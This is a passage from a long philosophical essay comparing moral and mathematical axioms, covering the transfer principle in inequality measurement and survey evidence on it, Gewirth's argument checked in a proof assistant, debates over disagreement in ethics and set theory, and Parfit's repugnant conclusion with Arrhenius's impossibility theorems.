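Someone who worries mainly about the poorest person may object that B leaves her more isolated. Under A, each person is 3 units ahead of the next. Under B, the poorest person still has 1 unit, but the second poorest is 4 units ahead of her.

The Gini index, the most popular measure of inequality, gives the opposite result. It is the sum of the differences between every pair of incomes, divided by the average income times the square of the number of people. The differences between the ten pairs here add up to 60 under A and 58 under B, and the divisor is 7 × 25, or 175, so the index falls from 0.343 to 0.331. The poorest person is now one unit further from the second poorest but one unit closer to the middle person, and these changes cancel out in the sum. The same happens for each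 of the two richest people. The index therefore falls only because the giver and the receiver are 2 units closer together. A student who thinks that the poorest person compares herself mostly with the next one up will not accept that the changes in her position cancel out.

Students mostly rejected monotonicity when the extra income went to someone near the top. They may have thought the poor would feel poorer as a result, in which case they could still accept a similar axiom about well-being, that it is good to make one person's life better if nobody else's gets worse. Support for monotonicity was higher when real money was at stake. In the Hannover experiment by Traub and colleagues, students acting as neutral planners followed monotonicity in 82.5 per cent of comparisons, against 61.6 per cent for the transfer principle. Schokkaert and Tarroux suspect that people in a laboratory assume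 the point is to earn as much as possible.

### What depends on the transfer principle

Suppose that two distributions share the same total income among the same number of people. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) set out a classic theorem, named after Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, by which the following claims are equivalent:

- One can get from A to B by a series of transfers from richer people to poorer ones.
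- Counting up from the bottom, the poorest person, the poorest two, the poorest three and so on always have at least as much between them in B as in A.
- B has at least as much total utility as A, whatever the link between income and utility, provided that more income never lowers utility and an extra unit never adds more for a richer person than for a poorer one.

In the Alfaland case, the running totals are 1, 5, 12, 22, 35 for A and 1, 6, 12, 22, 35 for B. B is ahead at the second total and equal to A at the others.

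Economists call a ranking by running totals the Lorenz ranking. It leaves many pairs of distributions unranked, but when it does rank a pair, every index that obeys the transfer principle ranks it the same way, including the Gini index, the Theil index and the Atkinson family. An economist who finds that one country is ahead on every running total can therefore call it more equal without having to defend a particular index. Without the transfer principle, she can still calculate a Gini index, but she has no general answer to someone who prefers a measure that ranks A above B.

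Some measures already violate the principle. One, also used by European statisticians, is the income of the richest fifth divided by that of the poorest fifth. It is 13 for both programmes because it ignores everyone in the middle.

The theorem also provides another argument for B. A utilitarian who thinks that extra income does more for poorer people, and that each person's utility depends only on their own income, has to prefer B even if she doesn't find the transfer principle self-evident. But a student who rejects B because of how the poorest person will feel would deny that utility depends only on one's own income.

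A critic of the principle could also weaken it, as the farmer's neighbour did when he limited the equality axiom to animals with backbones. The economists Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes proposed three weaker versions in 2006. Under the strictest, if a transfer gives something to one person, it must give the same amount to everyone poorer, and if it takes something from one person, it must take the same amount from everyone richer. Going from A to 2, 5, 7, 9, 12 satisfies this rule, because the two poorest gain one unit each and the two richest lose one each. Every ranking that follows from the weaker rule also follows from the original principle, but the weaker rule does not rank A and B.

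### Did the students misread the questions?

The main objection to these surveys is that the students may not have understood them. Barbara Jancewicz, a sociologist, gave 132 students in Warsaw an earlier questionnaire by the same two economists. It asked which distribution was more unequal, not which was better. Her paper *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined* reports that 38 per cent agreed with the transfer principle when it was put in numbers and 55 per cent when it was put in words. The original figures, from 1,108 students in four countries, were 35 and 60 per cent.

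In these surveys, more people agreed with the principle when it was put in words than when it was put in numbers, the reverse of the result for welfare. The wording may be part of the reason. The inequality question describes moving income from a person who has more to a person who has less. The welfare question describes person *i*, whose income is *x* units higher under one programme, and person *j*, whose income is *x* units lower, and such abstract wording is unlikely to appeal to anyone's sense of justice.

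Jancewicz then interviewed ten of her students, nearly all of whom had given puzzling answers. Most had not noticed that B came from A by a transfer. Some liked the even spacing of A. Some had ticked "the same" when they meant that they didn't know, and others had multiplied the numbers in their heads to make them look like real wages. When they read the principle in words, they pictured the rich giving to the poor. They found a poor person giving to someone slightly poorer much less appealing.

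The confusion over "the same" is a defect in the data. About a quarter of the Warsaw students said that inequality stays the same both when all incomes double and when everyone gets an extra 5 units. Anyone who accepts both as general rules has to say that incomes of 1,005, 1,008 and 1,010 are as unequal as incomes of 1,000, 1,600 and 2,000, since adding 1,000 to each of 5, 8 and 10 gives the first set and multiplying each by 200 gives the second. When Jancewicz asked students who had given both answers to rank the original examples side by side, most of them dropped one of the two.

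Failing to notice the transfer is different, because the question was which of two lists is more unequal. If the principle is true, B is more equal whether or not anyone knows how it came about. When the interviewees learned that their answers conflicted, they reluctantly either gave up the principle or changed their minds about B. One thought that moving money to poorer people was fair "except in the case here". This looks much like what Sidgwick said about promises.

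Later studies found that support depends on who gives and who receives. Jancewicz (2016), in *Income Inequalities*, collected results from several groups of students who had judged transfers starting from incomes of 2, 5, 9, 20 and 30:

| Transfer of one unit | Result | Share who agreed with the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | 3, 5, 9, 20, 29 | 54–85% |
| Richest to second poorest | 2, 6, 9, 20, 29 | 47–73% |
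| Second richest to second poorest | 2, 6, 9, 19, 30 | 40–60% |
| Middle to second poorest | 2, 6, 8, 20, 30 | 33–62% |

In most of these groups, only 10 to 17 per cent of the students agreed with the principle every time. The share was a third in a group that placed all the distributions on a single scale instead of comparing them in pairs.

Nearly all this evidence comes from students, but Aymeric and Magdalou surveyed a representative sample of 1,028 people in France. In numerical questions, their respondents agreed with the transfer principle 38 per cent of the time and with the strictest of the weaker versions 62 per cent of the time. Among people who had answered all four test questions correctly, these figures rose to 52 and 67 per cent. Misunderstanding therefore explains part of the opposition to the principle, but those who answered all four correctly still went against it almost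 half the time.

The Gini index nevertheless summarises these people's views fairly well. Aymeric and Magdalou estimated the weight each respondent gave to incomes at different ranks, and the median respondent's weights almost exactly matched the Gini's. *People's Evaluations of Income Inequality and the Gini Coefficient* (2019), a study of 105 students, found a correlation of 0.69 between a typical student's judgements and the index, which rose to 0.95 when the study averaged the students' judgements (1 would be a perfect match). Individual departures from the index evidently go in different directions and mostly cancel out. This supports a statistics office's use of the Gini when it has to publish one number, but gives less support to using the transfer principle as an axiom, because the average can fit the principle even if few people consistently accept it.

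### What a majority can show about an axiom

Schokkaert and Tarroux accept that majority support does not make a view of justice right, but they think surveys still matter, partly because a democratic government needs public support for its policies. They also suggest that reflective equilibrium should include other people's judgements. A philosopher who consults only her own intuitions may be a highly educated professor with an income in the top tenth, whose view of redistribution could easily be biased.

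There is also a mathematical reason to listen to majorities, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each of 620 students has a 55 per cent chance of being right about an axiom, and that their errors are independent. The chance that most of them are right is then about 99 per cent. But if each has only a 45 per cent chance, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 99 per cent. One can check how reliable people's guesses are about the age of a tree or the weight of an ox, but nobody has a comparable way to check their judgements about the transfer principle without first deciding whether it is true.

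Their errors are unlikely to be independent, either. Curry and colleagues attribute approval of their seven rules to natural selection and to the inventions of societies that needed to cooperate. If they are right, people would approve of helping kin whether or not there were any moral truth about it, so their approval is weak evidence of one. A moral realist could reply that cooperation is good and that evolution happened to lead people to the truth, but would need an argument for this beyond the survey results.

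Answers can also depend heavily on the question. In a Finnish survey that Schokkaert and Tarroux describe, researchers tried to measure how much more an extra euro matters to someone poor. They asked people whether they would tax high earners to help low earners if much of the money was lost in the transfer. The answers implied that the typical respondent thought a euro was worth at most about twice as much to someone on €800 a month as to someone on €3,300. But when the same people chose between two distributions of wages, their answers implied a ratio of at least seventy. Perhaps they distrusted the government, or thought that high earners deserved to keep their pay. Either way, we can't treat one of these figures as the public's moral premise, and surveys on population size or on discounting the future can have similar problems.

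Disagreement may be easier to interpret than agreement. If people who understand the transfer principle reject some of its consequences, as many of the French respondents did, it is hard to maintain that anyone who understands it will see it is true. It could still be self-evident in Sidgwick's sense, since people can overlook a self-evident truth, but its defenders would need to explain what those people have missed.

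Defenders of the principle can reply that if the poorest person in Alfaland suffers because her neighbour has pulled ahead, the list of incomes leaves out part of what matters, and the principle should apply to well-being instead. This would save the principle and respect the students' concern for her, but it assumes that such suffering ought to count. The economist Matthew Weinzierl gave Americans a case that listed people's well-being as well as their incomes, in which one person had become worse off, apparently out of envy. About half of them did not think she should be compensated.

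## Whether mathematicians really agree more than moral thinkers do

Students split over the transfer principle, and philosophers split over the major theories of right and wrong. Mathematicians seem not to split in this way, and there are two common explanations. The moral philosopher James Rachels pointed out that mathematicians have proofs, and thought that no such familiar method could reach moral facts. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, holds that lasting disagreement about foundations sets moral theory apart from mathematics. *Mathematical and moral disagreement* (Jonas, 2019) quotes Leiter as finding "a remarkable cross-cultural consensus" about mathematical truths but no common ground among moral philosophers.

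Clarke-Doane rejects both explanations. He claims that mathematicians are no better placed than moral thinkers to know that their axioms are true, so anyone who gives up on moral truth for lack of proofs or agreement should be ready to give up on mathematical truth as well. He does not claim that moral thinkers agree more than they seem to.

### A moral theorem

Clarke-Doane's first reply to Rachels is that people can derive theorems from axioms in ethics too, as the farmer did with her hens.

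The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made a much more ambitious attempt in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He hoped to manage without any moral axiom. In his view, anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have rights to freedom and well-being, and she contradicts herself if she denies it. Suppose the farmer is mending a fence. Gewirth would take her through roughly these steps:

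1. I am acting for a purpose of my own.
2. So I regard that purpose as good, at least for me.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I claim this right simply because I am an agent, so I must accept that every other agent has it too.

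Her neighbour is an agent, so she must respect his freedom and well-being. This duty may not extend to the hens, since it is unclear how far they act for purposes. Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which is related to the golden rule.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth’s Proof*, translated Gewirth's argument into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They were interested in it partly because others had proposed Gewirth's principle as a way to limit what very capable AI systems do. They needed a logic that could handle obligations and the word "I", which refers to whoever is speaking. To check that the logic's axioms were consistent, they had programs search for an interpretation that makes them all true, as Hilbert did by hand for geometry. One program found none, but another found one, which is enough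 to show that the axioms are consistent.

Isabelle accepted the proof of Gewirth's principle, but only after Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had spelled out several premises that are easy to miss in his prose. These include:

- Anyone who is an agent is one essentially.
- If an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible, so nobody ought to prevent it.

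The last is a variation on "ought implies can", which they added because the argument failed without it. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the software helped find and fix some issues in Gewirth's argument, all minor.

Gewirth's critics think his argument has a major gap. In the 1980s, Alasdair MacIntyre and Bernard Williams both objected that needing something is different from having a right to it. A chess player needs her queen and will try to stop her opponent from taking it, but she doesn't think he ought to leave it alone. Gewirth could answer that she can lose a queen and still pursue other purposes, while freedom and well-being are necessary for all of them. If the farmer denies that she has a right to freedom and well-being, she seems to be saying that other people may take them away, and Gewirth thought this contradicted her belief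 that she must have them. But she means that she needs them, and it does not follow that anyone owes them to her. She could try to protect them without saying what other people may or may not do.

The final step has a problem much like the one Sidgwick had with the egoist. Even if the farmer's need gives her a reason to protect her own freedom, consistency seems to require her to accept only that her neighbour's need gives him a reason to protect his.

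In the computer version, much of this dispute concerns the premise that lets an agent move from "good" to "ought". A critic can reject that premise and still accept every step of the proof. The premise also looks a lot like a moral axiom, and Gewirth had hoped to avoid needing one. A more modest version of his argument openly adds the axiom that all human beings have equal rights.

Clarke-Doane is right that a moral theorem can have a proof as rigorous as a mathematical one. Rachels could still respond that mathematical axioms are self-evident, so proofs from them show that theorems are true, while a proof like Gewirth's mainly helps people see which premise to argue about.

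### Self-evidence and whose opinion counts

Clarke-Doane answers, as Russell did, that mathematical axioms are often less evident than the theorems they imply. Under replacement, a standard axiom of set theory, swapping each member of a set for something else by a definable rule always forms a set. The axiom implies the existence of the enormous infinite number that George Boolos doubted. It also implies that there is a number you would reach by counting through all the whole numbers and then counting that far again. Most people who understand this second claim find it plausible, and Clarke-Doane thinks results like it are the reason to accept the axiom. If so, mathematicians rely on something like reflective equilibrium too.

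Someone who agrees with Leiter might say that almost everyone at least accepts these plausible results. Clarke-Doane concedes that few people argue about the foundations of mathematics, though their disputes extend even to arithmetic. But he thinks the number of people is irrelevant. If only a thousand people understand a claim and 400 of them reject it, the claim is no more self-evident than one that everybody understands and 40 per cent reject. He therefore counts only people who hold a view about which axioms are true. John Bell and Geoffrey Hellman have compared the disagreements among these people to religious schism.

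He adds that people's moral opinions tend to follow their religious and personal commitments, which makes it easier to attribute moral disagreement to bias. Mathematicians who disagree about sets usually have nothing to gain, so their disagreement should be more worrying.

Retreating to simpler claims, such as that one and one make two, may not show that mathematicians agree more than moral thinkers do. Clarke-Doane knows of nobody who believes in numbers and denies this claim, but he also knows of nobody who believes in moral truths and denies that burning babies for fun is wrong. Such claims also settle little, since Edward Nelson could accept that one and one make two while doubting that every number has a successor, and utilitarians and followers of Kant can both condemn burning babies.

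Clarke-Doane's way of counting probably makes mathematicians look more divided than they are. Someone who is content with the standard axioms has little reason to ask whether they are true, so doubters are likely to be overrepresented among those who do. His evidence is also mainly quotations, which show that some able mathematicians dissent but not how many.

There may well be majorities on some of these questions. Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, quote the philosopher Peter Koellner's report that the axiom of projective determinacy, which is incompatible with V = L, has won wide acceptance among set theorists who know the case for it. They reply that popularity is weak evidence, because mathematicians' attitudes to axioms often depend on where they trained, and Koellner studied with the axiom's most prominent advocate. That is a fair reason to doubt that the majority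 is right, but the majority still matters to Leiter's claim, which was about how much people agree.

### Observations and calculations

Mathematics might also have an advantage because scientists use it. Gilbert Harman observed that scientists appeal to mathematical principles to explain what they observe, but never seem to need moral ones. Paul Horwich has recently pressed a similar objection. Clarke-Doane (2024) responds in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, arguing among other things that in modern physics it is hard to say where the mathematical objects end and the physical ones begin.

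A simpler reply is that the success of physics may support arithmetic and calculus without supporting everything that set theorists assume. W. V. Quine, who helped make the argument from scientific success famous, thought that science gives no reason to believe in the largest infinite numbers that the standard axioms imply, and he called that part of the subject "mathematical recreation".

Russell and Gödel hoped that intuitions could support axioms as observations support scientific laws. Ash and Clarke-Doane think this comparison fails because scientists agree about what they observe. Some physicists explain the motions of galaxies with dark matter and others by changing the laws of motion or gravity, but they agree about what the telescopes show. When participants at a workshop on quantum mechanics voted on how to interpret the theory, the Copenhagen interpretation got 13 votes, many worlds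 8, and other interpretations 9, while 18 people chose "none of the above" or were undecided. Yet supporters of all these interpretations accept the same experimental results.

Set theorists, in contrast, disagree about the data. Some think it pathological for a set to be a member of itself, while others find such sets natural and use them in computer science. Moral philosophers disagree about the footbridge in much the same way. It is also hard to say whose intuitions are faulty. A colour-blind scientist knows that she is colour-blind, but a mathematician with unusual intuitions about sets has no similar reason to distrust them.

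But much of mathematics does have something like shared observations. Anyone who multiplies 142,857 by 7 will either get 999,999 or be able to find the mistake. Ash and Clarke-Doane accept that mathematics would be on a par with science if its data were limited to things like the outputs of computers. Their argument is about axioms that go beyond anything a person could calculate. In ethics, people have no comparable way to check their answers, even in everyday cases.

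Most mathematicians can ignore the dispute about axioms because they agree on which ones to use. Ash and Clarke-Doane compare this with chess, whose players agree on the rules without sharing any theory of the world. The mathematician Pierre Cartier says his colleague Pierre Deligne admitted to using the axiom of choice because it is convenient, without believing it.

### Equality and the variety of customs

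Franklin (2004), in *On the Parallel Between Mathematics and Morals*, thinks that basic ethical principles are as objective as mathematical ones, and that the variety of moral customs is no evidence against this. The same equations give Mercury and the Moon different orbits because the two bodies are in different places. Similarly, respect for persons may require one thing of a small tribe living at subsistence level and another of a rich welfare state.

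Some peoples have also been vague about large numbers, but nobody doubts for that reason that there are numbers above 40. We assume that these people had no need for such numbers and would have agreed with us if they had considered the question. Franklin thinks that many moral differences are like this. People everywhere seem to condemn lying to members of their own circle, but many have thought it acceptable to lie to slaves, enemies or foreigners. He considers this a mistake, which people can correct once they see that being a foreigner has nothing to do with a person's worth.

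He traces both subjects back to equality. One apple and another make two because they are equally apples, and he thinks moral rules depend on the equal worth of persons. Children seem to grasp the idea early. The psychologist Jean Piaget asked a six-year-old about a race between a big boy and a small one, and the child said the small boy should have a head start.

Mathematical mistakes are easier to correct than moral ones. Someone who doubts that there are numbers above 40 can settle the matter by counting 41 coconuts, but a slave owner could accept every fact about what his slaves think and feel and still deny that they are his equals.

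Franklin also leaves open what gives people their worth. He thinks this does little harm, since gamblers can agree that the faces of a die are equally likely without agreeing on what probability is. But it matters a great deal to the farmer, because her hens have little claim to worth if it depends on being rational and may have a good claim if it depends on being conscious.

Gill (2019), in *Morality is not like mathematics*, is more sceptical of the analogy between the two. He examines versions of it by Locke and three other early modern philosophers, and by three recent ones, including Clarke-Doane. He accepts that there are similarities but concludes that the differences are more significant.

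### Can both sides be right?

Jonas agrees with Clarke-Doane that mathematicians disagree about foundations. She thinks these disagreements are less of a problem than moral ones, because both sides of a mathematical dispute may be right.

Her argument relies on pluralism, the view that there are many mathematical realities rather than one. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins holds that there are many universes of sets, all equally real, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. He regards the question as settled because set theorists understand in detail where the hypothesis holds and where it fails. The philosopher Mark Balaguer goes further and holds that every mathematical object that could exist does exist, so every consistent theory describes some part of mathematical reality. On either view, two mathematicians who adopt rival axioms may be describing different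 structures, just as two geometers can study different spaces, and differ only over which structure is more useful or beautiful.

Jonas then asks whether someone who believes in objective moral truths could say the same. Suppose Peter thinks the right punishment for murdering for pleasure is death, and Mary thinks it is life imprisonment. Each might be right in a different "moral universe". If a moral universe is a culture's set of values, moral truth depends on what people think, which the believer denies. If it is a set of moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, the believer still has to say that only one such set is correct for this world, because Peter and Mary are arguing about the same prisoner, and the state will either execute him or not.

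One objection is that many mathematicians are not pluralists. Gödel was not, and Hugh Woodin has spent years working towards a new axiom that would settle the continuum hypothesis. Jonas replies that pluralism need only be coherent to show that mathematicians can disagree about axioms without casting doubt on mathematical truth. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that disagreement refutes belief in mathematical truth, but Hamkins and Woodin still disagree about whether there is one true universe of sets, and they cannot both be right.

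Clarke-Doane is also a pluralist about most of mathematics, but he makes an exception for arithmetic. One reason is that pluralists need to know which theories are consistent. A theory is consistent if no finite series of steps leads from its axioms to a contradiction, and mathematicians can translate the question of whether a theory is consistent into a question about whole numbers. If that question had no single answer, it would be unclear what pluralists were claiming.

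Clarke-Doane has used pluralism to separate realism from objectivity, which people often conflate. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), he says he thinks the two are in tension. Realism about a subject is the view that it has truths that don't depend on human minds or languages. A subject is objective, in his sense, if only one side in a disagreement can be right. Geometry can be real without being objective, since the parallel postulate is true of some spaces and false of others, whatever anyone thinks. He thinks set theory is similar.

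Clarke-Doane reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about ethics. In *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics*, he imagines a philosopher who convinces us that every consistent ethical theory is true of its own kind of obligation. Suppose the farmer could do the most good by lying to her neighbour. She ought to lie in the utilitarian sense of "ought" and ought not to in a Kantian sense, and both statements are true. She still has to decide what to tell him. Asking which "ought" she ought to follow won't help, because in the utilitarian sense she ought to follow the utilitarian one, and in the Kantian sense the Kantian one.

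An algebraist in a similar position could use whichever axiom suited her work. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are objective in the sense that they require a single answer, but that no facts, not even moral ones, can determine that answer, so a person has to settle what to do by making a decision.

This conclusion is controversial. The philosopher Sarah McGrath suggested that "ought" might have no rivals, just as some philosophers think that nothing is almost but not quite consciousness. Clarke-Doane replies that people could still wonder whether to consult moral facts at all. To decide to save a drowning child, you need to know that he is drowning and that you can reach him, but not that saving him would be good.

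Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, raises a different objection, suggesting that a person who sincerely accepts that she ought to tell the truth already intends to tell it, unless she is weak-willed or conflicted. On this view, if hearing about another kind of "ought" makes the farmer hesitate, she is reconsidering what she ought to do rather than whether to do it. That seems closer to how people ordinarily use the word. Even if Berry is right, the farmer and her neighbour may reach opposite conclusions about what to do with a barn they share.

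Letting each farmer follow her own view in her own barn would not quite solve the problem either. If hens' pain counts as much as equal human pain, a farmer who ignores it is doing serious harm and her neighbour has a reason to object, whereas a mathematician who ignores the axiom of choice harms nobody.

### Can anyone check a moral argument?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised another difference in *Morality Isn’t Logical* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong. Every system of logic he knew of had a reliable way to check whether an argument is a proof. Once a proof is checked in a consistent system, no other proof can establish the opposite. But people constantly overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments. As far as anyone knows, he wrote, a person thinking about fairness may just be taking "a random walk" from one conclusion to another. She might have reached a different conclusion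 if she had heard the same arguments in a different order or mood.

One of his examples was an argument that can run in either direction. Suppose the farmer is upset when a hen is hurt, and believes her concern should be proportional to the number of hens hurt. That belief doesn't determine which feeling she should start from. She could multiply her concern for one hen and conclude that she should be a thousand times as upset about a thousand injured hens. Or she could notice that a report of a thousand injured hens troubles her only a little, divide by a thousand, and conclude that she should hardly care about one.

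Several readers disagreed with Wei Dai. One pointed out that a valid moral argument stays valid whatever your mood, and that arithmetic rests on premises too. Wei Dai answered that he had meant the kind of reasoning people actually use when they think about morality.

Another reader compared moral thinkers to the Pythagoreans, who reasoned about numbers without careful definitions and quarrelled over whether irrational numbers exist. Later mathematicians made the concepts precise, and the reader suggested that moral philosophers might one day do the same. Wei Dai said he had never claimed this was impossible, only that nobody yet knew how to do it. A third reader thought that the order of arguments affects people in every subject, but that mathematical proofs reduce this effect.

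Vague terms are part of the problem. One commenter recalled a joke proof that every positive whole number is interesting. If some were not, there would be a smallest uninteresting number, and being the smallest would make it interesting. The proof looks rigorous, but "interesting" has no fixed meaning, and the commenter suspected that most moral arguments run the same risk. Sidgwick demanded clear and precise terms to prevent this, but few moral principles meet that standard.

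Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of questions affected professional philosophers' answers, which gives Wei Dai's worry some support. But this doesn't come close to showing that moral reasoning is a random walk, since answers can shift with question order and still be far from random.

When a reader asked Wei Dai for another subject that might be impossible to reason about carefully, he suggested the question of which sets really exist. Like Ash and Clarke-Doane, he saw a resemblance between moral philosophy and disputes about the foundations of set theory, so he was not contrasting ethics with all of mathematics.

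### Derivations, axioms and particular judgements

Mathematicians agree most about what follows from given axioms. Randall Holmes's proof that an unusual set theory called New Foundations is consistent was so intricate that very few people could follow it, but a version of it was verified in 2024 with the proof checker Lean. Most mathematicians would never adopt New Foundations, because it contradicts the axiom of choice, but they can all accept what Holmes proved about it. Experts do sometimes disagree about whether a proof is correct, as they did for years after Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of a famous conjecture in number theory in 2012.

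Moral thinkers can agree about derivations too, when somebody writes them out in enough detail. Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's theorem while denying that it supports utilitarianism, and a critic of Gewirth can accept the proof that Isabelle checked. But most moral arguments are in ordinary language and leave premises unstated, so people often disagree even about what follows from what. This difference between the two fields is probably the easiest to reduce, because it depends mostly on how much work people put into formalising their arguments.

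Mathematicians agree far more about which axioms to use than about which are true. They can work this way because someone who uses an axiom without believing it, as Deligne reportedly does with the axiom of choice, still learns what follows from it. In ethics, people disagree both about which axioms are true and about which to act on. A farmer who acted on the equality axiom might spend money on her hens that she could have spent on her children, and she would need a better reason for this than the axiom's convenience.

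Mathematics has its most lasting advantage in particular judgements. People can agree on the answer to any sum they are able to carry out, and they can always do more sums. These answers won't decide between rival axioms about enormous sets, but they do rule out many bad theories of arithmetic. People also agree on some moral judgements, such as the one about burning babies, but nearly every serious moral theory already fits those. The cases that would help to choose between theories, such as the footbridge, are the ones people disagree about, and a philosopher who invents a new case may find that people disagree about it too.

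## The repugnant conclusion: plausible premises, a disputed result

Philosophers disagree about the footbridge case as soon as they hear it. Derek Parfit found a moral argument that is harder to diagnose. Many philosophers find each of its premises plausible and its conclusion unacceptable, but they struggle to say where the argument goes wrong.

The argument belongs to population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Harsanyi did not have to choose between total and average well-being, because they never conflict when the population size is fixed. They can conflict when a farmer chooses between keeping ten hens in great comfort and keeping a thousand whose lives are only just worth living. Governments face the same question about people whenever a policy affects how many are born.

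In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considered the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. This view implies that for any population of ten billion or more people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He also showed how to reach it without the total view, from premises that are harder to reject.

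### Three premises

A simplified version of the argument, which Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, regards as a proof of the conclusion, has three premises:

- Dominance addition: if everyone in a population becomes better off, and some extra people with lives worth living exist as well, the outcome is better.
- Non-anti-egalitarianism: if two populations are the same size, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of well-being, it is better.
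- Transitivity: if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

Suppose that well-being can be measured in numbers, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Population A has a million people at 100. Population A+ has the same million people at 101, plus 99 million others at 1. Population Z has the same 100 million people as A+, all at 3.

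Dominance addition implies that A+ is better than A, because the original million are each a little better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z has as many people as A+, but they are all equally well off and their average welfare is 3 instead of 2, so non-anti-egalitarianism implies that Z is better than A+. It follows by transitivity that Z is better than A.

The same steps work for much worse lives. If Z is a billion people at 0.11, for example, the newcomers in A+ can start at 0.001, and Z again has a higher total and average than A+.

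Huemer supports dominance addition by asking what the people involved would want for themselves. The original million would prefer A+ to A, and the newcomers would rather live at level 1 than not live at all. Someone who thinks possible people's interests don't count should still prefer A+, because it is better for the million who exist either way. Rejecting non-anti-egalitarianism means thinking that equality can make things worse, which hardly anyone believes. As for transitivity, suppose the farmer thinks a brown hen better than a white one, a white one better than a speckled one, and a speckled one better than a brown one. She might then pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with the hen she started with.

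### Which premise each theory rejects

The average view ranks populations by average well-being. On critical-level views, an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some positive level. With a critical level of 5, one subtracts 5 from each person's well-being before adding the results, so somebody at 3 counts as −2.

| Theory | Value of A | Value of A+ | Value of Z | Best to worst | Premise rejected |
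|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 million | 200 million | 300 million | Z, A+, A | None |
| Average | 100 | 2 | 3 | A, Z, A+ | Dominance addition |
| Critical level of 5 | 95 million | −300 million | −200 million | A, Z, A+ | Dominance addition |

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but implies that adding one miserable person can be better than adding a thousand people with good lives, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding a thousand people at 50 to A would lower its average to about 99.95, while adding one person at −10 would lower it by far less.

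The critical-level view has a similar problem. A million people in torment at −100 count as −105 million, while 60 million people at 3 count as −120 million. The view therefore implies that it would be better for the million people in torment to exist than for the 60 million, whose lives are worth living. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson accept this result. The view also allows a milder version of the Repugnant Conclusion, because 100 million people at 6 would count for more than A.

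Other theories reject other premises. Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". On one version of his view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The 99 million newcomers have no level of well-being in A, so Z cannot be better for them than A, and it is much worse for the original million. A is therefore better than Z. But A+ is better than A, so if Z is better than A+, transitivity fails, because Z is not better than A. Narveson's view also seems too permissive. It would count a change as an improvement if the change slightly benefited everyone now alive and created ten billion people in constant agony, because nobody would be worse off than they would otherwise have been.

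Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin reject transitivity. Parfit at one time preferred the view that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse even if it brings great benefits to other people. This view requires giving up non-anti-egalitarianism. Parfit admitted that Haydn's music is only slightly inferior to Mozart's, which makes it hard to see why no amount of Haydn could compensate for losing Mozart, and at times he found his own view crazy.

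Another group of theories gives extra lives full value in a small population and less and less value as the population grows. Parfit objected that if the value of a new life depends on how many people have ever lived and how happy they were, a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know about the ancient Egyptians.

### Whether to trust the repugnance

The argument is valid, so someone who is sure that Z is worse than A can conclude that a premise is false. Huemer rejects this reasoning because he thinks the intuition that Z is worse is the least trustworthy part of the problem. He suspects that people ask which world they would prefer to live in, which ignores how many others get to live. They also cannot picture large numbers, which he illustrates with a joke about a man who panics because he thinks an astronomer said the sun will burn out in five million years, then calms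 down when she repeats that it will take five billion.

People also underestimate what small amounts add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if you could fold it in half fifty times. And it is hard to imagine a life that is only just worth living without imagining one that is dreary or worse.

Like Singer's explanation of the footbridge intuition, these points give a person reason to discount her judgement about Z but don't show that the opposite judgement is right. They may also apply to the premises. A+ contains 99 million people at level 1, and someone who can't picture them doesn't have a very clear idea of what she is approving when she accepts dominance addition. Huemer can reply that dominance addition is a general principle, which one can assess without picturing any particular population, and this will persuade people who trust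 principles more than judgements about cases.

### Theorems about every possible theory

Since each known theory has some unwelcome consequence, one might hope for a better theory. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems that limit this hope. An impossibility theorem is a proof that a set of individually attractive axioms cannot all hold together. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out the simplest of them. It has four conditions:

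- Quality: some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population of people with lives barely worth living.
- Dominance addition, in a weaker form: making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: take a group of well-off people, a lower level of well-being, and any level in between. If enough other people are at the lower level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the level in between.
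- Egalitarian dominance: if everyone in one population is equally well off, and better off than anyone in another population of the same size, the first population is better.

No complete and transitive ranking of populations can satisfy all four conditions. Suppose the excellent population in the first condition is A, the million people at 100. Raising them to 101 and adding newcomers at 1 gives a population no worse than A. With enough newcomers, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at 2, and better still for everyone to be at 3. So a large population at 3 is better than A, which the quality condition rules out.

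These premises are weaker than Huemer's. For example, someone can accept inequality aversion without agreeing that an outcome is always better if it has more equality, higher total welfare and higher average welfare. The theorem also covers theories that nobody has thought of yet.

In a theorem published in 2000, Arrhenius used a longer list. In Eckersley's informal summary, any complete ranking must imply at least one of these:

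- the Repugnant Conclusion
- the Sadistic Conclusion
- that a population can be better than another of the same size despite having a lower total, a lower average and less equality
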